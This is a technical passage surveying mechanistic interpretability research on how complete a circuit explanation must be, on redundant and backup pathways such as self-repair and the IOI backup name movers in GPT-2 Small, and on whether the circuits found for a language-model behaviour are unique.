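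### How complete the path should be

A researcher could repeat this step for each intermediate result until the explanation reaches the input. The explanation would then satisfy the stricter definition of "mechanistic", which requires a complete path. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this definition excludes most early work in the field.

Explanations based on induction heads don't meet this requirement, even when they are more detailed. In "ABABA", an early head records at each "B" that the previous token was "A". At the final "A", an induction head uses this record to attend to a "B" and copies information from it. This account still leaves out the steps before and after these two.

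Including every local cause would make the explanation unmanageable. For example, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablating 4,065 features in one layer of a network trained on biological cells and finding 1,393,850 connections to features in three later layers. An earlier study that traced only 30 selected features had found 52,116.

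But a complete path doesn't have to include every detail. The toaster model covers the whole path from the dial to the alarm with three variables. A researcher could likewise describe the network as reading the numbers, determining whether they are increasing, and predicting the next one. Each variable could stand for hundreds of features. The researcher would still have to test the intermediate variables themselves, because two effects may cancel and leave the output unchanged.

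Recent methods try to include upstream causes selectively. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that learns relations between features in successive layers and treats the output as an additional target. The circuit can therefore include a feature because of its relation to another feature. If such a method relies on prediction, researchers still have to intervene on the network to confirm that it uses the relation.

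*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) builds a graph for each prompt, from the input tokens through features to the output logits. It replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which approximate their computation using interpretable features, and adds a term for the remaining error. It then keeps the 4,096 features with the most downstream influence and prunes the graph to the smallest one that retains 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence. Because the calculation treats attention patterns as fixed, it can't explain why a head attends to one token and not another, which is a large part of what needs explaining about an induction head.

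### Which local causes to keep

Mueller's advice depends on the purpose. Someone editing or pruning a network may need only the parts that directly affect the output. An explanation meant to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs should also include some of the parts that build its intermediate results, giving priority to those that most shorten the description of the behaviour. In the Pythia circuit, the features for lists of numbers help to explain succession in general. Another feature responded to numbers inside citations, probably because the data contained many of them, and an explanation can omit it with little loss.

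Varied data helps to separate the two, because a feature that matters only for citations will have a small average effect on a mixed set of texts. But the same averaging can remove a rare but important mechanism. Mueller also recommends testing a circuit on new data that differs in controlled ways from the data used to find it.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on five Pythia models, using the task of continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They grouped tokens by frequency, extracted a circuit for each group, and tested each circuit on the other groups. The circuits contained different connections, but most of these also helped with tokens from other groups. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

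A researcher who looked only at rare tokens might have mistaken some of those connections for a special mechanism. Still, the search selected connections by their effect on the output, so the shared core may omit upstream causes. Testing the number detectors in Pythia-70M would require measuring their effect on the succession feature again, using lists of years or page numbers instead of the original lists.

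## Detecting several pathways that lead to the same output

A part right next to the output can still fall below the effect threshold for inclusion in a circuit. If two parts do the same job, removing either one alone changes the output little, so a search that tests parts one at a time may leave out both.

### How pathways combine

Mueller explains the problem with an example from Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Overdetermination occurs when two causes are active at once and each is enough for the effect, as when both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have broken the bottle. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one cause at a time implies that neither throw broke it.

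Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. This is called preemption, which means that one cause produces the effect and prevents a second, sufficient cause from producing it. Suzy broke the bottle, but it would have broken without her because Billy's rock would have hit it.

Pathways can also be additive, with each contributing a share of the effect, or they can oppose each other. The table shows a tiny network for each arrangement, with an input x, two units h1 and h2, and an output y. The values of y are for x = 1, and "without" means the researcher has set the unit to zero.

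| Arrangement | Network | Intact | Without h1 | Without h2 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | h1 = x, h2 = x, y = h1 + h2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overdetermination | h1 = x, h2 = x, y = h1 or h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preemption | h1 = x, h2 = x and not h1, y = h1 or h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposing | h1 = x, h2 = h1, y = 3h1 − h2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ablating the units one at a time reveals both of them in the additive and opposing networks. In the other two networks, the researcher has to ablate both units together to detect either, and the results don't show which of those two arrangements the network has.

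Saturation has nearly the same effect as an exact "or", which real networks seldom compute. Suppose a neuron applies a sigmoid to its input, which is −4 plus 8 for each of two earlier neurons that is active. With both active, the neuron's activation is almost exactly 1. Removing one lowers it to 0.98, and removing both lowers it to 0.02.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination in a large language model. When an effect has several causes, they are usually additive, so each can be found separately. Mueller still objects to letting a search miss a few redundant parts, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then systematically miss parts that encode those kinds.

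### One variable carried by two units

Causal abstraction has a simple way of describing the overdetermined network. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, "x is on", and the output copies it. The researcher then has to decide which units carry that variable. There are four pairs of base and source inputs:

| Base x | Source x | Predicted output | Output after swapping h1 | Output after swapping h1 and h2 |
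|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Matching the variable with h1 alone gives the right result on three of the four pairs, an IIA of 75%, and h2 alone gives the same score. Matching it with both units gives the right result on all four. The high-level model is right, but an alignment map that includes only one of the units is too small. A researcher who tested only single units might mistakenly conclude that the model was wrong, or that it was right only for some inputs.

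Causal abstraction can treat redundant parts as one variable, but only if the search covers them together. DAS can do this easily if h1 and h2 belong to the same activation vector. The two units are always both 0 or both 1, so a single direction that weights them equally carries the variable. If h1 and h2 are instead attention heads in layers 4 and 9, a search over individual heads will miss the combination. A search over the residual stream after layer 9 could find it, because the stream contains both contributions, provided the heads write to the same token position.

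Merging the units also leaves the high-level model with no counterpart to removing h1 alone, so it can't predict what that would do. Someone who wants to delete a behaviour from the network needs to know that there are two units to remove.

In the preemption network, h2 acts only when h1 is off. At x = 1, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. Setting h1 to 0 switches h2 on and the output stays at 1, so the total effect of h1 is zero. But with h2 held at 0, setting h1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the direct effect of h1 is 1. Both effects are zero for h2. The test still passes on all four pairs when the two units are swapped together.

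Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, simple ablation would find the primary cause and miss the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates partially. Here the backup compensates fully, so ablation finds neither unit. If the output were h1 + 0.7h2 instead, removing h1 would lower it from 1 to 0.7. Ablation would then show an effect of 0.3 for h1, although its direct effect is 1, and a circuit search with a threshold of 0.5 would still discard it.

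### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known backups in a language model. It studies how GPT-2 Small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

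Wang and colleagues explained this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which follows three main steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Induction heads detect the same thing by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

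To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, replacing their activations with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name. They selected the eight heads with the most direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact network, only four of these behaved much like ordinary name movers. Of the rest, two copied both names equally, and two copied "John" in different ways.

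The circuit also has an opposing pathway, in which two negative name mover heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the network less confident, which would reduce the penalty for mistakes during training.

A circuit can pass the usual faithfulness test even when it leaves out backup heads. The test removes everything outside the circuit and compares the output with the whole network's. The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the network's logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, so by this measure it was the better explanation.

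Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness: the circuit and the network should still give similar results after the same parts are removed from both. The simpler circuit fails when the name movers are removed, because it lacks the network's backups. The full circuit did well on random sets and on whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the network, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even the full circuit is incomplete.

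Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backups compensate when name movers are removed. In their version of the task, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their original activations, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This shows that the backups' response helped keep the output stable. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

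### Self-repair in larger models

Self-repair is the general name for this behaviour, in which other parts of the network change their contribution after an ablation, so the output changes less than expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared two measures of each layer's importance, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

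The first measure was the total effect of ablating a layer, which meant replacing its output with its output on an unrelated prompt. The second was the layer's direct effect, which is how much its own term added to the logit of the most likely token, with the final rescaling step held fixed. This can be calculated because the residual stream is a sum. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own term and also disturbs later layers that depend on it.

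This happened because later layers compensated for the ablated one. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones. Some late MLPs lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact network, but lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. Together, the two changes restored about 70% of the logit lost to ablations in the middle layers.

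Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. McGrath and colleagues could not explain what causes self-repair. A network never loses a layer in normal use, so the ability to compensate for a lost one looks like a waste of parameters.

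Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on the full range of training text, in models of several families and sizes. They found self-repair there too, but it did not fully restore a head's direct effect, and its strength varied a great deal between prompts. On some prompts, later parts of the model overcorrected.

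Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair, in which the rest of a model partly compensates for a removed attention head. The first is the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by its size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, every remaining contribution has a larger effect on the logits. The second, which they call anti-erasure, involves a small set of neurons that normally counteract what the head writes and do so less when the head is gone.

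The importance of rescaling seems to vary. When Gong and colleagues held rescaling fixed in the IOI task, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effect, so rescaling explains little of that growth.

### Backups or counterweights

Anti-erasure raises the possibility that some self-repair is not a response to damage. In the opposing network in the first table, h1 adds 3 to the output and h2 subtracts 1. Because h2 copies h1 both before and after the ablation, removing h1 also stops h2 from subtracting 1. The output therefore falls by 2, although h1's direct effect is 3, and a researcher might mistake the difference for repair of a third of the loss.

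Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair is of this kind. They call a part such as h2 a counterweight. They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the difference between the logits for "true" and "false".

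Ordinary ablation compares only two states, present and absent, so it can't separate a part that switches on from one that responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the core's signal gradually. They paired each statement with one that had the opposite truth value but otherwise the same wording, and set the core neuron's activation to

m − λΔ/2

Here m is the average of the neuron's activations on the two statements, Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one, and λ is the dose. If the activation is 3 on this statement and 1 on the other, then m = 2 and Δ = −2. A dose of 1 gives the original activation, 3. A dose of 0 gives 2, which carries no information about which statement was the input. A dose of −1 gives 1, the same as ordinary patching.

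Zero ablation corresponds to a dose of −2 in this example, so it goes further than swapping in the opposite answer. The dose also varies across pairs of statements, which may explain some of the noise in earlier results.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later part contributed to the right verdict. A backup that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the core's signal drops below some level, and then suddenly more. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

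contribution = own + γλ

The first term is what the part contributes independently of the core, and a negative γ means the part contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the response is smooth, but that another smooth curve might fit too.

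They chose the 81 parts for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may not be typical. They also studied only one task in these four models. In the IOI task on GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, all with negative slopes.

A head can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution at full dose. Gong and colleagues found that the IOI backups already added 0.57 towards the right name in the intact network. The backups contributed more with each name mover removed, which fits a gradual response. Calling them dormant therefore exaggerates how much they change when name movers are removed.

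A high-level model has to represent a proportional response differently from a true backup. If the response is proportional, one equation covers the intact network, the damaged one and every degree of damage in between, and the opposing part belongs in the explanation even when nothing has been removed. A true backup needs a separate condition, such as "h2 acts only when h1 is off", and plays no part in explaining the intact network's output. Three of the ten IOI heads did not follow the line, so a single account may not cover all ten.

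### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

In many cases, two parallel pathways are both active and both contribute to the output, so no repair is involved. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an example that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced this with an attribution graph, which shows how interpretable features influence one another and the output.

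On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital. The Texas and capital features raise the logit of "Austin" both directly and through features for saying "Austin". There is also a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

The high-level model "find the state, then find its capital" is correct but incomplete. It predicts that replacing Texas with California will change the answer to "Sacramento". The shortcut still favours "Austin" after the replacement, so getting "Sacramento" shows that the two-step route is stronger than the shortcut, but not that it is the only route. The shortcut would be easier to see in the logits, where "Austin" should remain higher than the high-level model predicts. IIA would not detect the shortcut because it compares only the final answers.

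Queloz and Beckmann consider such cases normal for language models. They also cite parallel routes for doing addition, and circuits that perform the same task but share few connections.

### Checks for missing pathways

Researchers can look for missing pathways with the following five checks. It makes sense to do them in order because later checks use the results of earlier ones. The compute figures are for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small and one pair of inputs.

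| Check | Runs of the network |
|---|---|
| Patch every head in both directions | 290 |
| Compare direct and total effects | No further runs |
| Ablate again after removing three heads | 284 |
| Test every set of two heads | 10,296 |
| Test every set of three heads | 487,344 |
| Vary the data | All of the above for each new pair |

**Patching in both directions.** A guide by Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), explains why the direction matters. Call the input that produces the behaviour clean and the altered input corrupted. Noising patches corrupted activations into a run on the clean input, and denoising does the reverse. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean input and both 0 on the corrupted one, and a later part C depends on them:

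| Arrangement | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A and B | Changes C | No change |
| C = A or B | No change | Changes C |
| C = A + B | Changes C | Changes C |

If C needs only A or B, corrupting A doesn't break C while B is clean, and when both are corrupted, restoring A is enough to restore C. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks C, and when both are corrupted, restoring only one doesn't restore C.

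*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* sorts connections by running a circuit search once with noising and once with denoising. Connections that appear only with noising belong to "and" arrangements, those that appear only with denoising belong to "or" arrangements, and those that appear in both are additive. In its experiments, "or" arrangements typically joined backup paths for the same function, while "and" arrangements often joined paths for different functions that the task required. The two searches need comparable thresholds, because otherwise an additive connection may pass only one and be put in the wrong group.

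Most circuit searches use only noising, so they miss part or all of an "or" arrangement, in which either A or B is enough to produce the output. A search that removes connections one at a time will discard A and then keep B, because B has become necessary. A search that estimates every effect from gradients in the intact network will miss both. Asking for the smallest faithful circuit makes such omissions more likely, because a circuit needs only one branch of an "or" to reproduce the network's output.

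Two-way patching can't find a backup that is inactive on both inputs. In the preemption network, h2 is 0 whether x is 0 or 1, so patching its value from one input into the other changes nothing. Mueller suggests also injecting a high activation into inactive parts. Setting h2 to 1 when x is 0 changes the output, but this shows only that h2 could produce the effect, not that the network ever uses it this way.

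If a head's direct effect on the logits is much larger than its total effect, later parts may be compensating or a counterweight may be present. Telling these apart requires patching at intermediate strengths. The runs for two-way patching already supply the activations needed to calculate the direct effect. The comparison is of little use for early heads, which act mostly through later parts and may have almost no direct effect.

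**Ablating again.** Once a researcher has found some important parts, removing them may expose others. Gong and colleagues give each remaining part a score:

growth = effect of removing the part after the known parts are gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

In the preemption network, with h1 as the known part, h2 scores 1 − 0 = 1. A unit with no connection to the output scores 0. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single parts in the intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part, so a second ablation is necessary. Without subtracting the effect measured in the intact network, parts that were already important there would also score highly.

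They tested the score on the IOI task by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

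The results beyond this circuit are weaker. In twelve further tests on four types of head, the score agreed with an independent measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a first set of parts to remove. If complete compensation has hidden even the primary part, the researcher first has to find it by denoising or from its direct effect.

**Testing sets of parts.** Removing parts in combination needs no starting point, but there are soon too many combinations to test. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one part at a time, always the one that increases the effect most. This works when the parts only partly compensate for each other. In a perfect "or", where either of two parts is enough to produce the output, removing just one has no effect, so the search can't pick out either part to start with. It is more efficient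 to test parts already suspected of compensating for each other, such as heads that attend to the same tokens or parts that showed up only with denoising.

Two parts of a network can also look redundant because the test inputs are too similar. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help the network predict the names of countries. On questions that contain both kinds of term, either neuron may be enough, and merging them into one variable would give a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On questions about only rivers or only elections, the merged variable would fail, so the high-level model would need two variables.

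## Deciding between different circuits that explain the same behaviour

When a network can compute the same output in several ways, two searches can return different circuits that both pass the usual tests. The network may contain two mechanisms, or each circuit may describe only part of a single mechanism. The tests may also be too easy, so that a circuit can pass without describing what the network does.

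### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of a behaviour. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every candidate explanation, and tried two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, the researcher finds a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then works out what each neuron in it computes. In the algorithm-first strategy, which causal abstraction uses, the researcher writes down an algorithm, then looks for neurons that carry its variables, using IIA as the score.

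Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer. They then interpreted the neurons of each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. For the algorithm-first strategy they tested only two algorithms:

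- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

There were 159 ways to match the algorithms with neurons at an IIA of 100%, and each algorithm had at least one. This happened even without the flexible translations that can make almost any algorithm fit.

One circuit can have many interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, A and B, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "A or B" if both 1 and 2 count as "true", and "A and B" if only 2 does. Both interpretations may remain valid if other neurons compute whatever else the output requires, and each neuron with such a choice multiplies the number of interpretations of the whole circuit.

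These counts exaggerate the number of different mechanisms, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Two matches can also both be true, since one group of neurons may carry "A or B" while another carries "A and not B". Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but give different algorithms or locations. Such explanations contradict each other only if each is meant to be complete.

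The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. More than one explanation remained even when only the simplest were kept.

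These are toy networks. A larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but even that network is far simpler than a language model.

### Two circuits with few connections in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2 Small, mainly on the IOI task, where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. Their search gives each of the network's roughly 32,500 connections an adjustable score that determines how likely the search is to keep it. Everything outside the circuit contributes zero. The network's weights stay fixed, while training adjusts the scores to minimise

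task error + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × incompleteness + λ₃ × overlap

The incompleteness term favours circuits whose removal makes the rest of the network fail. The overlap term, which is new, adds up the probabilities of keeping connections that are in an earlier circuit, which steers the search towards a different solution.

This produced two circuits, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. They share 96, or 4.1% of the 2,351 found in either circuit. Each circuit chose the right name on every test prompt. With A's connections removed, the rest of the network was right 46% of the time, about the same as guessing between two names.

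The overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 connections (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500). Of the heads, MLPs and other nodes that appear in either circuit, 64% appear in both.

They then ran the search twenty times. The circuits had 929 connections on average and an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in all twenty. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence against a common mechanism, but it could equally be evidence for a small one. If each search had kept a random 3% of the connections, the chance of finding even one connection in all twenty circuits would be practically zero. The 11 connections alone also reach an accuracy of over 90%. Three of them, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, reach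 86.7%.

Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is dispensable. When they prohibited the three connections, the search no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. It did find good circuits after they split the prompts by the order of the names, but this split makes the task easier. In "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is the second name. If that is true of every prompt, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the second name, without detecting which name is repeated.

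### What a circuit does in isolation

Chen and colleagues claim that the alternative circuits are present and active when the network runs normally. But their main experiment measures what a circuit does when everything around it is set to zero, a state the network never reaches by itself. The search looks for a circuit that gives the right answers in that state, among an enormous number of combinations. The result shows what the network's weights can do, which may differ from what they do in the intact network.

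The chain of three connections runs through head 7 in layer 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as one of the two negative name movers. In the intact network, this head attends mostly to the right name and lowers its logit. In the isolated chain, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then lower each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice, which would explain why "Mary" comes out ahead. If so, the chain gets its answers from a head that makes the right answer less likely in the intact network.

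Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with other methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, and they varied only the order in which it processed the heads within a layer. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep, but replaces the others with activations from an altered prompt instead of zeros. The table shows the results for IOI. The share in the last column tends to fall as the number of runs rises, so comparing rows for the same method is safer.

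| Search | In every circuit | In at least one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method, with the overlap penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 0.15% |
| Main method, different random seeds only | 20 | 6,560 | 0.30% |
| ACDC, zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC, activations from another input | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, scored on the right name | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning, scored on all probabilities | 226 | 787 | 29% |

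With ACDC, the circuits overlap much more when the missing activations come from another input. With Edge Pruning, they overlap more when they must reproduce the network's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues think the circuits look more stable than they are in the second result, because the stricter score keeps connections that matter only for other tokens. But a circuit that reproduces more of the network's behaviour is also a better candidate explanation of what the network does. Even under the stricter conditions, about 71% of the connections appear in some circuits but not others, so the circuits are not unique in any of these tests.

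The overlap penalty also matters, since two circuits that differed only in their random seed shared 18.5% of their connections, compared with 4.1% for A and B. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help. If the search found accurate circuits there too, a circuit's accuracy in isolation would be weak evidence of what the network had learned.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each of 40 connections adds a fixed amount, between −1 and 1, to the logit difference. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 of them, and each choice adds a total between −10 and 10. If we divide that range into 2,000 intervals of 0.01, each interval contains over 400,000 choices on average. Many sets of connections must therefore have almost the same effect.

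This argument assumes that each connection adds a fixed amount, which isn't true in a real network. It also weakens as prompts are added, because two circuits are less likely to match on all of them by coincidence. Finally, the counting shows only that two circuits give nearly the same output as each other. The proof separately assumes that they match the intact network.

### One mechanism with interchangeable connections

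Makou and colleagues compared circuits for rare and common tokens. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each of five token groups in each of five Pythia models, and found that circuits differed even between runs on the same token group. They suggest that a search samples from a class of interchangeable circuits. When either of two connections would work, a small difference in the data may decide which one the search keeps.

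Besides testing each circuit on the other token groups, they patched activations between runs on rare and common tokens, and found the internal representations interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different parts of the network in six of these transformers, and the circuit tests then found differences in both structure and function.

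So the tests are unlikely to have missed a large difference in the Pythia models. They could have missed an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points, depending on the model. They also did not distinguish between token positions or between features inside a component, so a specialised mechanism might still exist at particular positions or in particular features.

The results of Makou and colleagues conflict less with those of Chen and colleagues than they first appear to. Both studies found circuits that differ in most of their connections but share a small core that accounts for much of their performance. Makou and colleagues did not force their circuits to differ, and they used activations from altered inputs and scored all the output probabilities. The IOI circuits also had more in common under those conditions. For the copying task, the better-supported explanation is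 therefore one mechanism with some interchangeable connections. For IOI, the question is still open, but the low overlap alone doesn't establish two mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This removes connections that a run kept by chance, but it can also remove a necessary step. If any one of three connections can perform that step and each run keeps one at random, each appears in about a third of the runs, so the combined circuit contains none of them.

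### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

A set of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so a researcher can test them all. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a small study of language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

The first experiment used ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions. However, replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, which weakens the case that these neurons help the model to recall capitals. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation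 of 0.12.

The network needs these neurons to be active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital. Zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal that later parts of the network depended on. A circuit search based on zero ablation could include such neurons in an explanation of how the network recalls that Paris is the capital of France, even though they do the same thing when the question is about Sweden.

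The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The main character is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and patched in their activations from the question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while patching random neurons never did. Fewer than 12 neurons were often enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest successful subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

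In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Simple addition can produce this result without two redundant mechanisms. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 logits and patching any one of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. Patching any four of them then changes the answer, so the 12 neurons can be split into three separate groups that each change it. No group is a backup for another, because patching just one group is enough to make the right answer lose.

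The data fit this explanation fairly well. The effects of the neurons were roughly additive, and separate subsets were much more common when the model's lead was below 4 logits (13 of 15 cases) than when it was higher (4 of 13). In the example, changing the answer when the lead is 7.5 takes eight of the 12 neurons, so any two such groups must overlap. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact figures need confirmation. Part of the patching effect was general disruption, since activations from unrelated two-step questions also reduced the lead considerably.

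### Whether the circuits are simultaneous sufficient causes

None of these results clearly shows strict overdetermination, where two causes, each sufficient on its own, are active at once in the intact network. In 2024, Mueller found no documented cases of this in large language models.

Circuits A and B don't show this pattern. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy falls to about chance. If B were enough in the intact network, the network should still have answered correctly, just as the bottle still breaks when only one child throws a rock. Either B needs the 96 shared connections or the rest of the network interferes with it. The search also favoured circuits whose removal makes the network fail at the task, so it was not designed to find causes that can replace each other.

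In the most suggestive result, removing any one of the chain's three connections from the otherwise intact network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Both overdetermination and preemption would produce this pattern. The result is also strange for a chain, since cutting one link should already disable it and cutting a second should add little. The connections must interact through other routes, and until someone explains how, the result is weak evidence for either arrangement.

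A better test would use two circuits that don't feed into each other. The researcher records both circuits' activations in the intact network, then removes one circuit while holding the other at its recorded values. If the answer stays right whichever circuit is removed, but is wrong when both are removed, then each circuit was already enough to produce the right answer. Holding the activations fixed rules out the possibility that the remaining circuit is a backup that responds only after the other is removed.

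### Whether there has to be one explanation

One of the two responses to non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues set out is to adopt stricter criteria for explanations. People generally prefer a single coherent account, and someone who wants to understand how a network computes XOR may feel that 45,500 incompatible ones leave the question unresolved. Researchers could, for example, require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with a causal justification for anything left out.

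The pragmatic response is that an explanation only has to support prediction and control. Uniqueness then matters less, but only when the explanations agree on every intervention the user cares about. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Circuits that explain the same behaviour can still disagree about interventions. If a neuron belongs to one perfect XOR circuit but not to another, and each circuit is offered as the complete mechanism, they predict different effects of deleting the neuron, so a pragmatist has as much reason as anyone to run that experiment.

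Queloz and Beckmann reject the expectation that a behaviour should normally have one mechanism. They call the organisation of language models polyphonic, and find this at three levels: several features for one concept, several pathways within a circuit, and several circuits for one task. They compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced every day. Each new panel reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own, and on the last day the jury has to give a single verdict. The notes vary in quality, no juror has seen the whole case, and other jurors could have done the work of those who were absent.

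The evidence is stronger at some levels than at others. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is a second pathway in a network that is running normally. The evidence for separate circuits that can each do the whole task relies heavily on Chen and colleagues, so the doubts about zero ablation apply there too.

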